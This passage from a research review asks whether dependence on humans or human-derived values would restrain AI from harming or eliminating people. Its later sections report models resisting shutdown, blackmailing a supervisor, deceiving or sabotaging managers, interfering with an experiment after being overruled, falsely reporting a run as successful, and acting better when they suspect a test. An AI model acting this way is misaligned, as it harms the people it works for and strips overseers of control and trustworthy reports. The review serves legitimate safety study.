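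In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt expected about half of all people to die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points of that 25%, killing during the takeover for about 5, and an active wish to kill people for 4. In the discussion that followed, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from 25% to 35%. Soares seems not to have changed his view. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, he said that if AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

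Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and his result depends heavily on how likely AIs are to have any motivation to keep people alive. He gives an 85% chance that they will have at least a slight one, either because they care themselves or because they expect someone else to compensate them. If they do, he gives a 20% chance that it won't be enough, so the chance that it exists and is enough is about 70%. A commenter who accepted most of his reasoning could not justify a figure above 15% for the motivation. Using 15% instead of 85% lowers the combined chance to 12%.

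## Historical and biological cases of dependence that ended or lasted

People on both sides of this debate often argue from examples instead of estimates. Tractors took over the work of horses, which suggests that being useful doesn't protect anyone for long. But mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply most of their energy, have lasted for more than a billion years, which suggests that usefulness can sometimes give lasting protection. The table lists the cases cited most often.

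| Who depended on whom | For what | Did a substitute arrive? | What happened to the weaker party |
|---|---|---|---|
| American farmers on horses and mules | Pulling power | Yes, tractors | Numbers fell by 87% in 38 years |
| Farmers on cattle and chickens | Meat, milk and eggs | Not yet on a large scale | Numbers rose and living conditions worsened |
| Cells on mitochondria | Energy and essential chemistry | In one known lineage | Survived almost everywhere but lost their independence |
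| Rulers on citizens | Taxes, work and soldiers | Partly, where there is oil | Disputed, but probably less political influence |

### Horses

American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, explains that tractors did more work in less time and for less money. A 1943 study found that using a tractor instead of mules cut operating expenses for some jobs by up to half.

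The decline sped up over time, from about 3% a year between 1920 and 1940 to 6% a year in the 1940s and 10% a year from 1950 to 1958. In 1940 there was still only one tractor for every four farms, so anyone extrapolating from the first twenty years would have greatly overestimated how long farms would keep using horses. Work animals lasted longest on small cotton and tobacco farms in the South, whose owners often couldn't afford a tractor. But by 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still used work animals did so on fewer than ten days a year.

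Farmers didn't fear their horses, so T in the elimination inequality was close to zero. They gave them up because they had a cheaper way to do the work. In 1956, the number of horses and mules slaughtered for animal food, mostly for cats and dogs, equalled about 49% of that year's fall in the number of horses and mules on farms.

The United States had 6.65 million horses on and off farms in 2023, according to the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study*. Some still work on ranches or pull Amish buggies, but the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) finds that people now use horses mostly for sport, recreation and therapy. It credits the industry's survival partly to how horses "tug at the human heart".

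Horses therefore survived largely because people liked them or enjoyed using them. This favoured some kinds over others. Thoroughbred breeders registered about 2,000 foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, while mules found no comparable new use. An AI that kept humans for its own enjoyment might similarly keep only the kinds it enjoyed.

### Cattle and chickens

Farmers still need cattle and chickens, and there are far more of both than there were before industrial farming. But this need hasn't given hens good lives, because a farmer needs the flock's total output, not the wellbeing of each bird.

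Suppose a barn can hold either 1,000 free-roaming hens that each lay 250 eggs a year or 4,000 caged hens that each lay 200. Caging raises the barn's yearly output from 250,000 eggs to 800,000, even though each hen lays fewer. A farmer who wants eggs therefore has a reason to keep more hens in worse conditions.

Whether an AI would treat people this way depends on what it needed from them. Unlike a hen, a chip engineer who resents her captors can hide a fault or teach her apprentice badly. An AI that needed skilled and willing work would have some reason to treat the workers well. It would have less reason if it needed only human bodies, behaviour to study, or a large number of people who approved of it.

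### Mitochondria

The forum essay *The AI apocalypse myth* argues that an AI would be as foolish to kill humans as humans would be to destroy their own mitochondria. It calls the relationship between AIs and humans a symbiosis, a close partnership between different organisms.

Commenters raised the usual objection that this dependence is temporary, and one compared it to Uber's reliance on human drivers while it tried to develop self-driving cars. The essay's author eventually agreed, but compared AIs to a child who becomes independent of its parents, and doubted that the child would then murder them. That may be true, but the argument now relies on the AI's affection for us and no longer on the example of mitochondria.

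The comparison with mitochondria is also less comforting than it seems, because mitochondria descend from bacteria that once lived independently and can no longer do so. Karnkowska and Hampl (2016), in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, report that 1,000 to 3,000 of their genes disappeared or moved to the host cell's nucleus as the partnership developed. *A mitochondrion-free eukaryote contains proteins capable of import* adds that cells now make more than 95% of mitochondrial proteins outside the mitochondrion. If humans came to depend on an AI civilisation in the same way, they would survive as parts of it, unable to live or reproduce without it.

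One lineage has even lost its mitochondria. *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe that lives in animal guts, belongs to a group that lives with little or no oxygen and has other ways to make energy. Its ancestors still needed iron-sulphur clusters, small chemical units that every cell requires and that mitochondria normally assemble. They acquired bacterial genes for a different assembly system, and the mitochondria then disappeared. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* (Novák, Treitli and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the loss in three related species and dated it to about 100 million years ago.

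Karnkowska and Hampl stress that cells rarely lose their mitochondria completely, and part of the reason supports the argument from complex goals. A mitochondrion does several jobs, and a cell can't safely lose it until something else does all of them. The parasite *Entamoeba histolytica* has a shrunken remnant of a mitochondrion that neither makes energy nor assembles iron-sulphur clusters. The parasite still keeps this remnant, probably because it makes sulphur compounds needed to form cysts. An AI that needed humans for twenty things might similarly keep them after it had found substitutes for nineteen. But the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* got their substitute by accident, whereas an AI could list all twenty things and look for a substitute for each.

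Some kinds of partnership also create much more dependence than others. *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (Fisher, Henry and colleagues, 2017) compared 106 partnerships between bacteria and hosts such as insects, plants and worms, using experiments that removed the bacteria and measured the host's survival, growth or reproduction. Hosts did 52% worse without bacteria that parents pass to their offspring, but only 21% worse without bacteria that each generation picks up from its surroundings.

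The usual explanation is that inherited bacteria reproduce only if their host does, so the partners' interests coincide and they adapt to each other over many generations. An AI can copy itself without any human having a child, so it is more like the hosts with weaker dependence. A long history together may not increase dependence either. Among the 54 partnerships with a known age, Fisher and colleagues found no significant link between age and dependence.

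A harmful partner can also replace a useful one. Krüsemer, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Sodalis infection eliminates ancient insect symbiont*, injected a new bacterium into grain beetles whose ancient symbiont helps them build their hard outer covering. By the third generation, the old symbiont was missing from all six infected insects examined. More than half of the beetles injected with the new bacterium were dead by day 50, while 80% of the uninfected beetles were still alive on day 80. An AI that needed humans might likewise fail to protect them from a rival AI that didn't need them.

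### Lovelock's cool planet

James Lovelock, who developed the Gaia hypothesis that living things help keep the Earth habitable, argued in his book *Novacene* (2019) that intelligent machines would need organic life to control the climate. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Nautilus, 2020), adapted from the book, he calls these machines cyborgs and says that "initially at least" they will need humans and the whole organic world to keep the Earth cool.

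Living things cool the planet. For example, tiny sea creatures build shells that lock away carbon dioxide as chalk and limestone. In *Gaia's Fever*, Lovelock fears that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could disable such processes. He thinks that if the Earth's average temperature then rose from about 15°C to 47°C, the heating would become irreversible and make the planet like Venus, too hot even for silicon-based minds.

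Even if Lovelock is right about the climate, plankton and forests, not people, do most of this cooling. Noema's *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* describes Daisyworld, a computer simulation he created with the scientist Andrew Watson to show how Gaia works. Black daisies warm a planet by absorbing light and white daisies cool it by reflecting light, and together they keep its temperature steady without any people. In Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, he says humans contribute more through intelligence than through metabolism. But he expects cyborgs to become millions of times more intelligent than us, so they would hardly need our intelligence.

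Cyborgs would also have plenty of time to find another way to keep cool. Springer Nature Communities' *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene* reports that the Sun has brightened by 20% over 3.5 billion years, or about 0.6% every 100 million years. Cyborgs could offset the next 100 million years of brightening by using mirrors to reflect 0.6% of the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs. An asteroid strike would give them less warning, but mirrors would help then too.

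Lovelock himself suggested such a substitute. *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (Powell, 2019) reports his idea that cyborgs might cover large areas of the Earth with mirrors. Later they might replace plants with silicon equivalents, such as trees that bear batteries instead of fruit, and the oxygen level would fall sharply. Lovelock expected that organic life would probably die out eventually and that the cyborgs would not grieve for us. Under his argument, machines have a temporary reason to preserve forests and oceans but very little reason to preserve people.

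### States that need their citizens less

Rulers who need their citizens less are the closest human parallel. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), in which this case is central, argues that governments have served their citizens reasonably well partly because they needed them to pay taxes, work and fight. A state that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

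A rentier state gets much of its income from oil or other rents instead of from taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues say that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal.

They offer rentier states as an illustration and don't measure how much oil affects political rights. Political scientists disagree about the size of the effect, because oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways besides oil. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, as the theory would predict, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil in the North Sea and still is. People can therefore keep rights they won while their rulers needed them, even after some of that need is gone. But Norway still depends on its workers, so it doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work mattered.

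Rulers with oil money have also often paid their citizens generous benefits rather than letting them starve, so oil states are better evidence for loss of control than for extinction.

AI could go further than oil in freeing rulers from dependence on their citizens. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police and army, and these people can refuse orders or join a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this check by taking over surveillance and fighting, while taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages. Laws that AI systems drafted and interpreted might also become too complicated for people to use in their own defence.

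"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may become richer but lose influence over an economy that serves them less and less. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities, which could plausibly end in extinction. A government could prevent poverty by sharing out the profits from AI, but its citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

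Kulveit and colleagues accept the reply from dependence's premise that being needed protects people, but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that companies and governments will keep replacing people because their competitors do, and that the protection will disappear without any AI deciding to harm anyone. This doesn't require an AI with a simple goal, or even one that disobeys its owners. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while machines still needed human technicians and soldiers, those people would keep some bargaining power.

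### Wolves, bees and jellyfish

The forum essay that forecasts cooperation or avoidance, mentioned in the first section, draws its optimism from a wider range of cases. It argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually end up in one of three stable relationships:

- **Mutualism.** Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young. The wolves seem to leave the young alone because the monkeys help them find rodents, and the monkeys may gain protection from other predators.
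- **Avoidance.** Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, but people find it easier to swim elsewhere than to exterminate jellyfish. Rival gangs often divide up a market for similar reasons, since a desperate opponent can do a lot of damage.
- **Indifference.** People hardly ever think about plankton.

The essay also describes imaginary bees in 10,000 BC who foresee the rise of humans and worry about it. Humans could indeed destroy them, but the bees might overlook pollination, which gives humans a reason to keep them alive. An AI might find a similar use for us, or spare us in case it found one later. It could also tell us what it wanted, whereas people can't explain tasks to ants, which might otherwise be useful for working in tiny spaces.

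An AI might be far more powerful than any animal. According to the essay, this gives us no reason to expect killing to become more likely, because greater ability would make cooperation and avoidance easier as well as killing.

This answer leaves out what the AI would gain by killing humans. Suppose that destroying a rival species would gain an agent 20 units of resources but use 100, while avoiding it would use 5. Destruction would leave the agent 80 units worse off and avoidance only 5, so it chooses avoidance. Now suppose better technology cuts the resources needed for both options to a tenth. Destruction then uses 10 units and still gains 20, which leaves the agent 10 units better off, while avoidance leaves it half a unit worse off, so the agent chooses destruction. Similarly, people who could not have cleared a forest with stone axes did so once they had chainsaws, even though chainsaws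 also made it easier to build around the trees.

The essay acknowledges that indifference can be deadly, as when people unintentionally wipe out rainforest species. It also counts domestication as a tolerable outcome because a pet Bengal cat no longer has to hunt for food, though humans who want to govern themselves might not find it tolerable.

### What these cases can establish

These cases are a biased sample. Optimists cite bees and mitochondria, and pessimists cite horses. Looking at living species also favours the optimists, because it leaves out any species that a stronger one exterminated long ago.

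Biologists have found that some insect groups have replaced their symbionts far more often than others. *Alternative Transmission Patterns in Independently Acquired Nutritional Cosymbionts of Dictyopharidae Planthoppers* reports that planthoppers and related insects have done so repeatedly. *Unity Makes Strength* lists only two known cases in which aphids replaced *Buchnera*, their main symbiont. If one group of insects is a poor guide to another, we can't use either to estimate how likely an AI would be to replace the humans it depends on.

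The cases can still refute sweeping claims. The replacement of horses shows that millions of useful workers can lose their protection within a few decades of a substitute arriving, and the survival of mitochondria shows that a stronger party doesn't always discard a weaker one, even over a very long time. We can't infer from either case how soon an AI would find a substitute for people, or how much it would care about them afterwards.

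An AI might also be able to redesign or replace humans far more freely than any of these dependent parties could redesign or replace their suppliers. Cells could do so only through chance mutations and gene transfers, and rulers can't breed a new kind of citizen. Farmers came closest, since they bred hens to lay more eggs and bought machines built to replace horses. Their animals fared worse than the other suppliers in these cases. But unlike horses, which had no influence over what farmers valued, people choose how to train the AI systems that depend on them.

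## Tests of whether human-derived values restrain language models

People write most of the text that language models learn from, and several writers think this protects us. They argue that an agent that has learned many values from people will not sacrifice humanity for its other goals, however useful that would be. In terms of the elimination inequality, they expect V, the final value the agent places on humans, to be large enough to keep people safe even if the agent does not need them.

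Researchers can test part of this claim by putting language models in invented situations where harming someone would help the models reach a goal, then counting how often the models cause the harm.

### Wanting power and wanting it at any price

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that writers on AI risk often run together:

- **Goal realisation:** some things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of reaching its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
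- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** those agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people rob banks, and far fewer try to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because most people would fail, but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

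An AI's values could be slightly wrong without leading it to do serious harm, as in Thorstad's example of a system that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea. He describes two errors that would be serious enough to lead an AI to disempower humanity. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI counts the disempowerment of humanity as much less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", the AI would gain so much towards its other goals that the gain outweighs even a strong objection to disempowering humanity. For example, suppose an AI counts disempowering humanity as a loss of a million units and gains one unit from each theorem it proves. It would leave people in charge if a takeover let it prove 900,000 more theorems, but not if a takeover let it prove two million more.

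Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. One simple agent was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys instead of opening chests with them. But he doubts that systems that understand human instructions would make such mistakes on a catastrophic scale. He tried an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, what it would do with this goal, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it said it would not, because its aim was to save lives.

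The exchange is good evidence that GPT-4o understood what was wrong with the plan, but weak evidence about what an agent would do, because Thorstad thought of the plan himself and asked the chatbot for its opinion. Russell's superintelligence, by contrast, could carry out the plan and would benefit from it.

### Plans that never come to mind

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel makes the stronger claim that a language model's learned values would stop it from even considering such a plan.

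His argument starts from the number of options an intelligent agent faces. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, different ways. No agent can examine them all, so it has to discard most of them in advance. Evolution gave animals ways of doing this, such as a bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry before it finds out whether the berry is poisonous. He argues that a language model discards options by choosing plausible continuations of a text, and that what people have written makes wicked continuations implausible. If asked to maximise paperclip production, it might propose new materials or better machines, but he puts the probability that it would propose using human flesh at zero.

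The probability that a language model will produce a murderous plan can't be zero, because the model normally gives every possible next word some chance of appearing. If a model produced such a plan once in 100 million answers, and people asked it ten billion questions, it would produce about 100 such plans. This would matter little if a person read each plan before it could be carried out, but a lot if an agent acted on them.

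A more serious problem is Heylighen's assumption that the training texts are highly unlikely to include criminal plans for murder or theft. Crime novels, court reports and histories are full of them. He also allows an exception to his estimate of zero, since a model may have read the commentaries on Bostrom's paperclip story.

An AI could also kill people through a series of steps that each look ordinary, such as repeatedly clearing land for one more factory. A filter that checks how normal each step seems might never stop the series.

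Heylighen also argues that an AI could never finish eliminating its obstacles, because it would have to plan for termites, sunspots, meteorites and everything else that might get in its way. But an agent can remove one obstacle without listing the others, just as a government can defeat a rebellion without planning for every other threat.

He concedes that a model trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and he expects developers to prevent this with further training. Tests in which models blackmail people therefore don't refute his claim about human flesh, but they are evidence against his reason for it, which is that learned values filter out unethical steps before a model takes them.

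### What models learn from people besides kindness

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to the assumption that an AI must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. He writes that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex than that. Models acquire a vast range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from human writing, and he thinks later training mostly selects among these instead of creating a new goal. This training can also teach a model how to carry out its tasks, so it doesn't have to work out its methods purely from its goal.

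This supports the idea that language models have complex, human-derived goals. But Amodei suggests that models with such goals could still be dangerous. A model might rebel because it has read many stories about AIs that rebel. It might decide to exterminate humanity because people eat animals, or because it has concluded that it is in a video game and must defeat the other players. It might also develop a violent or paranoid personality. Some of these dangers arise because the model learned from people, since a paperclip maximiser would have no moral objection to eating animals.

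Amodei also doesn't think that having many AI systems would necessarily protect us from one with a dangerous personality, as having many people often protects us from a dangerous person. Developers train their systems in similar ways, and many copies may come from the same few models, so the same thing could go wrong with all of them. He considers this a real risk, but rejects the view that it is inevitable or that anyone can show from first principles that it is probable.

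Alex Turner, whose theorems on power-seeking appeared earlier, tries to separate what we can know without studying an AI's psychology from what we can't. On his website, turntrout, he argues that an AI doesn't pick successful plans at random. He is replying to people who think ambitious tasks are dangerous in themselves, because a random plan that succeeded at, say, running a copy of a human brain on a computer would probably kill everyone.

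He imagines a hallway with apples behind a one-way door at one end and bananas behind a one-way door at the other. In the few minutes he has there, he can't get both fruits, whatever he thinks or wants, but the hallway doesn't determine which one he chooses. Similarly, the world determines how much less likely a safe plan is to succeed than a dangerous one (the alignment tax), but the AI's psychology determines whether it accepts the lower chance.

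Suppose success is worth 100 units to an AI. A harmful plan has a 90% chance of succeeding, and the AI counts the harm as a loss of 40, so the plan is worth 50 to it. The AI prefers a safe plan with a 60% chance, which is worth 60. If the task gets harder and the safe plan's chance drops to 40%, that plan is worth 40 and the AI chooses the harmful one, though its values haven't changed. An AI with an absolute rule against the harm would choose the safe plan in both cases. Turner allows that training hard for success might produce the kind of mind that chooses dangerous plans, and he doesn't argue that AI is safe.

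### Blackmail in a fictional office

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", in which AI agents choose harmful actions over failing at their goals, gave models free access to a fictional company's email. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the scenario that attracted most attention. Claude 4 could infer from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown.

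The researchers tested 16 models from different companies in similar scenarios. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that they found blackmail rates of 79% to 96%, apparently for the models most prone to it. Models often went ahead despite direct orders not to cause harm, and more often when their written reasoning treated the situation as real. Models in the earlier study also took harmful actions in scenarios involving corporate espionage and murder, according to a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), so putting a person's life at stake did not reliably stop them.

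These results are the clearest evidence against Heylighen's filter, because the models used blackmail without being asked to. Heylighen could answer that an inbox containing both an affair and a deadline resembles the start of a thriller, which makes blackmail a plausible continuation. That may well be the explanation, but it would mean that learned plausibility can lead a model towards harm as well as away from it.

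The rates show what models can do under pressure, not how often they would do it in ordinary work. A member of Anthropic's alignment team said the point of the exercise was to have results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). Critics say such tests entrap the models. Amodei replies that real training may accidentally contain similar traps, which developers may recognise only afterwards.

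Newer models do much better on the same tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail and espionage scenarios on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and found no harmful act in 48 runs. A true rate of up to about 6% could still produce no cases in 48 runs, so the result doesn't rule out occasional blackmail.

It is also unclear whether the newer models have acquired better values or have only learned not to blackmail anyone in situations that look like the tests. The scenarios have been public since 2025, and The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic responded to the tests by changing its training methods and adding material that explains the principles behind good behaviour. *Narration-of-Thought* says that a real test will need harder and less public scenarios.

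### Finishing the task or shutting down

Amodei summarises a common argument for expecting AI to seek power: a model trained by reward on many different tasks may learn that power helps with all of them, and then seek power in every situation. Avoiding shutdown would be an early sign of this.

Schlatter and colleagues looked for that sign in 13 leading models, in an experiment that Thorstad reviews. Each model had to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, it was told that using the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

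Telling models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining either exactly how to comply or the reason for the shutdown. Explaining the reason worked even when they were going to wipe the model and replace it with a better one.

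Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from the experiment. It involved one task that could not hurt anyone, clearer instructions removed most of the resistance, and most of what remained came from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to infer that models will do anything to survive.

But the results count against Heylighen's view that a language model has no motivation to preserve itself because it did not evolve to survive. Shutting down would have stopped the models from finishing their list of maths problems, which gave them a reason to avoid it even without an evolved wish to live. This is how an instrumental goal is supposed to arise. No person stood to lose anything, so the experiment didn't test how much the models valued people.

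### Ten models with the same temptations

*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tests a wider range of misconduct in less dramatic settings. It draws on an idea from criminology, that people commit fraud when they feel pressure, see an opportunity and can justify it to themselves. It has 35 scenarios, one for each combination of seven industries and five instrumental goals, including survival and resources. In each scenario, an AI agent working on a few routine office tasks comes across a threat to one of these goals and a dishonest way to respond, such as deceiving its managers or sabotaging their work.

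Each of ten models went through every scenario 25 times, producing 875 responses. Another AI model judged the responses, and its verdicts on a sample of 105 agreed fairly well with a human expert's. The researchers also removed the threat, the opportunity or both. The table gives the percentage of responses that the judge marked as misaligned for six of the models.

| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
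|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

All of these models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved about 300 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6, so learning from people can't explain the difference. It more likely comes from how each company trained its model afterwards. The results support Turner's point, since the models faced the same options and chose very differently.

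The last column supports Heylighen to some extent, because models almost never misbehaved without a threat or an opportunity. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also support Thorstad's view that an AI can see how a harmful act would help it and still decline to do it. Sonnet 4.6's predecessor misbehaved in 7% of responses, and GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4, so developers seem to be getting better at preventing misbehavior.

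Grok 4.20 behaved almost as badly when it had only an opportunity as when it also faced a threat. Removing the threat (T in the inequality) would not have made it safe, because it would also do harm for gain.

Some models did harm without seeming to understand the situation. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of its responses, but its written reasoning showed full awareness of the threat, the opportunity and the ethical problem in only 30%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning did in 99.8%. Good values can't stop an AI from causing harm it hasn't noticed, and an AI transforming a planet's industry might overlook many harms.

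### How much harm a goal is worth

These tests count misdeeds but don't show how a model weighs a goal against a harm. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tests one openly available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It pairs 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts, with stakes ranging from short delays to 100 deaths. In each conflict, the model can protect its goal only by causing the harm.

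They first measured the model's preferences separately, by asking it which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harms would be worse to cause, for every possible pair. Researchers have often used such comparisons to rank a model's values. The answers were consistent enough that a single scale of importance predicted the model's preference in 99% of pairs of goals, and a single scale of severity predicted it in 98% of pairs of harms.

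They then used both scales to predict what the model would do in conflicts between a goal and a harm:

leaning towards harm ≈ a + b × (importance of the goal) − c × (severity of the harm)

where a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. A score of 0 means the model is equally likely to choose either option. At +1 it chooses harm 73% of the time, and at −1 it does so 27% of the time. This formula explained about 56% of the variation in conflicts that the researchers had held back, compared with 23% using only the goal and 30% using only the harm.

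The model therefore gives weight to harm, and more weight to worse harm, but largely as something that a sufficiently important goal can outweigh. This makes Thorstad's rapid swamping possible. It doesn't show that the model would accept harm of any size. The formula leaves almost half of the variation unexplained, and the scale of harms stops at 100 deaths, so nobody can use it to predict how the model would weigh eight billion.

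In the simplest version of the test, the model had to pick one of two options and then act. In 135 of the 252 conflicts it almost always did the harm, and in 62 it almost never did. If Heylighen's filter worked as he describes, the first number would be close to zero. However, the model couldn't look for a better option than the two it was given, and it is much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

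### Saying no and doing it anyway

Jaipersaud and Creager also put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios and varied how the model had to answer. The model chose the harmful action 47.8% of the time when it described its next action in a sentence, and 73.8% of the time when it had to issue the action as a command to a software tool.

This is a problem for Thorstad's example, because GPT-4o was only describing what it would do. An AI might give a thoughtful answer about curing cancer but behave worse once it controlled a laboratory.

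Another of their experiments is more favourable to him. They wrote one of the two answers into the transcript as if the model had already given it, then told the model to act. After a harmful answer, it took the harmful action about 98% of the time, compared with about 3% after a refusal. So a model's words can predict its actions very well, at least when the action follows immediately and the choices are the same. Thorstad's question is much less similar to the situation in Russell's laboratory.

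A low rate of harm can also be misleading. The researchers turned the same 94 conflicts into a simulated mailbox and made the model discover more and more for itself:

- When the prompt stated the facts and the harmful option, the model did harm in 45.3% of runs.
- When it had to work out which action would save its goal, the figure was 25.4%.
- When it also had to find the relevant messages, the figure was 2.8%.

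The last figure is low partly because the model neither did the harm nor refused in 84% of those runs. In the remaining 16%, it did the harm about one time in six. A more capable model would reach the decision more often, so its rate of harm could rise even if its values stayed the same.

### Disobeying for good reasons

Most of these tests set human values against some other goal, but Lynch and colleagues also found models causing trouble because of values that many people share. In one of their scenarios, an AI agent works for a fictional project at an AI company. The team plans an experiment that the agent believes would remove a model's ability to say it withdraws consent. The agent has already objected, and its managers have overruled it.

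The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and concealed what it had done in 11. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, concealed its interference once. The other ten models never concealed any interference, but many of them blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs.

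An agent that cares whether others consent probably has more reason to spare humanity than a paperclip maximiser does. But it may also have more reasons to disobey, since people who care deeply about something often resist orders that go against it. Human-derived values can therefore make extinction less likely while making humans more likely to lose control of the AI.

This restraint can be inconsistent, even within the same scenario. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 worked for a fictional founder who was closing his company. In one run, it helped him hide a suspicious payment from investors. In a different run, it recognised the fraud, passed information to a lawyer and warned the investors, even though the founder had told it to stop.

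Heylighen considers such inconsistency a strength because it lets an agent adapt to different situations. But it is a weakness when one bad decision can't be undone. An AI that refuses a catastrophic act 99% of the time, and faces the choice 500 times, has less than a 1% chance of refusing every time.

Lynch and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank models, because they were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It concealed its interference in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, so its suspicion doesn't clearly explain what it did.

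### Restraint that only looks like restraint

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Amodei writes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's pre-release tests. When researchers altered a test model's internals so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse.

Researchers often look for bad intentions in a model's written reasoning. In one run of the scenario about consent, Lynch and colleagues could read Gemini 3.1 Pro's plan in its reasoning. The model concluded that cancelling the experiment openly would fail, replaced the experiment's data with zeros, and reported that the run had completed successfully. It disclosed the change only when its manager asked direct questions. But the researchers treat written reasoning with caution, because it may not reflect how a model reached its decision. A model that left such a plan out of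 its reasoning could look obedient.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about models' values. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the company's models to be very low, though not completely negligible. Low risk could come from good values or from limited abilities.

An AI that couldn't defeat humanity will leave people alone whether it loves them, needs them or doesn't care about them. The safety record of today's models is therefore weak evidence that V is large.

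### Being valued and being needed

Besides appealing to learned values, Heylighen argues that no AI could gather useful new information about the world on its own, so it would need to work with people and their instruments. This is a version of indirect necessity. It would give even an AI with no concern for people a reason to keep them until it found a substitute, whereas restraint that comes from valuing people could continue after that.

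The experiments don't separate these two kinds of restraint. A model that declines to blackmail its supervisor may care about the supervisor, follow a rule against blackmail, suspect a test or expect to need the company later. Zhang and colleagues vary the threat and the opportunity, which correspond roughly to T and R in the inequality. Jaipersaud and Creager vary the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm. Neither experiment varies D by changing whether the model needs the person it could hurt.

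Researchers could test whether needing a person restrains a model from harming them by making a small change to the existing scenarios. Suppose a model can protect its goal by harming a technician. In half of the runs, only this technician can repair the servers that the model's work depends on. In the other half, a robot can repair them just as well. Everything else stays the same, including how much the technician would suffer. If the model harmed the technician in 10% of runs when it needed them and 30% when it didn't, the need would have reduced the rate of harm by 20 percentage points.

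The researchers would also have to check that the model had noticed its dependence, because the reply from dependence assumes that the agent knows what it needs. They could add a third version in which the robot arrives a month later. A model might spare the technician until then and do the harm afterward, which would be a very small-scale version of the gradual replacement that Ngo described. If the researchers ended the test before the robot arrived, they would record that model as safe.
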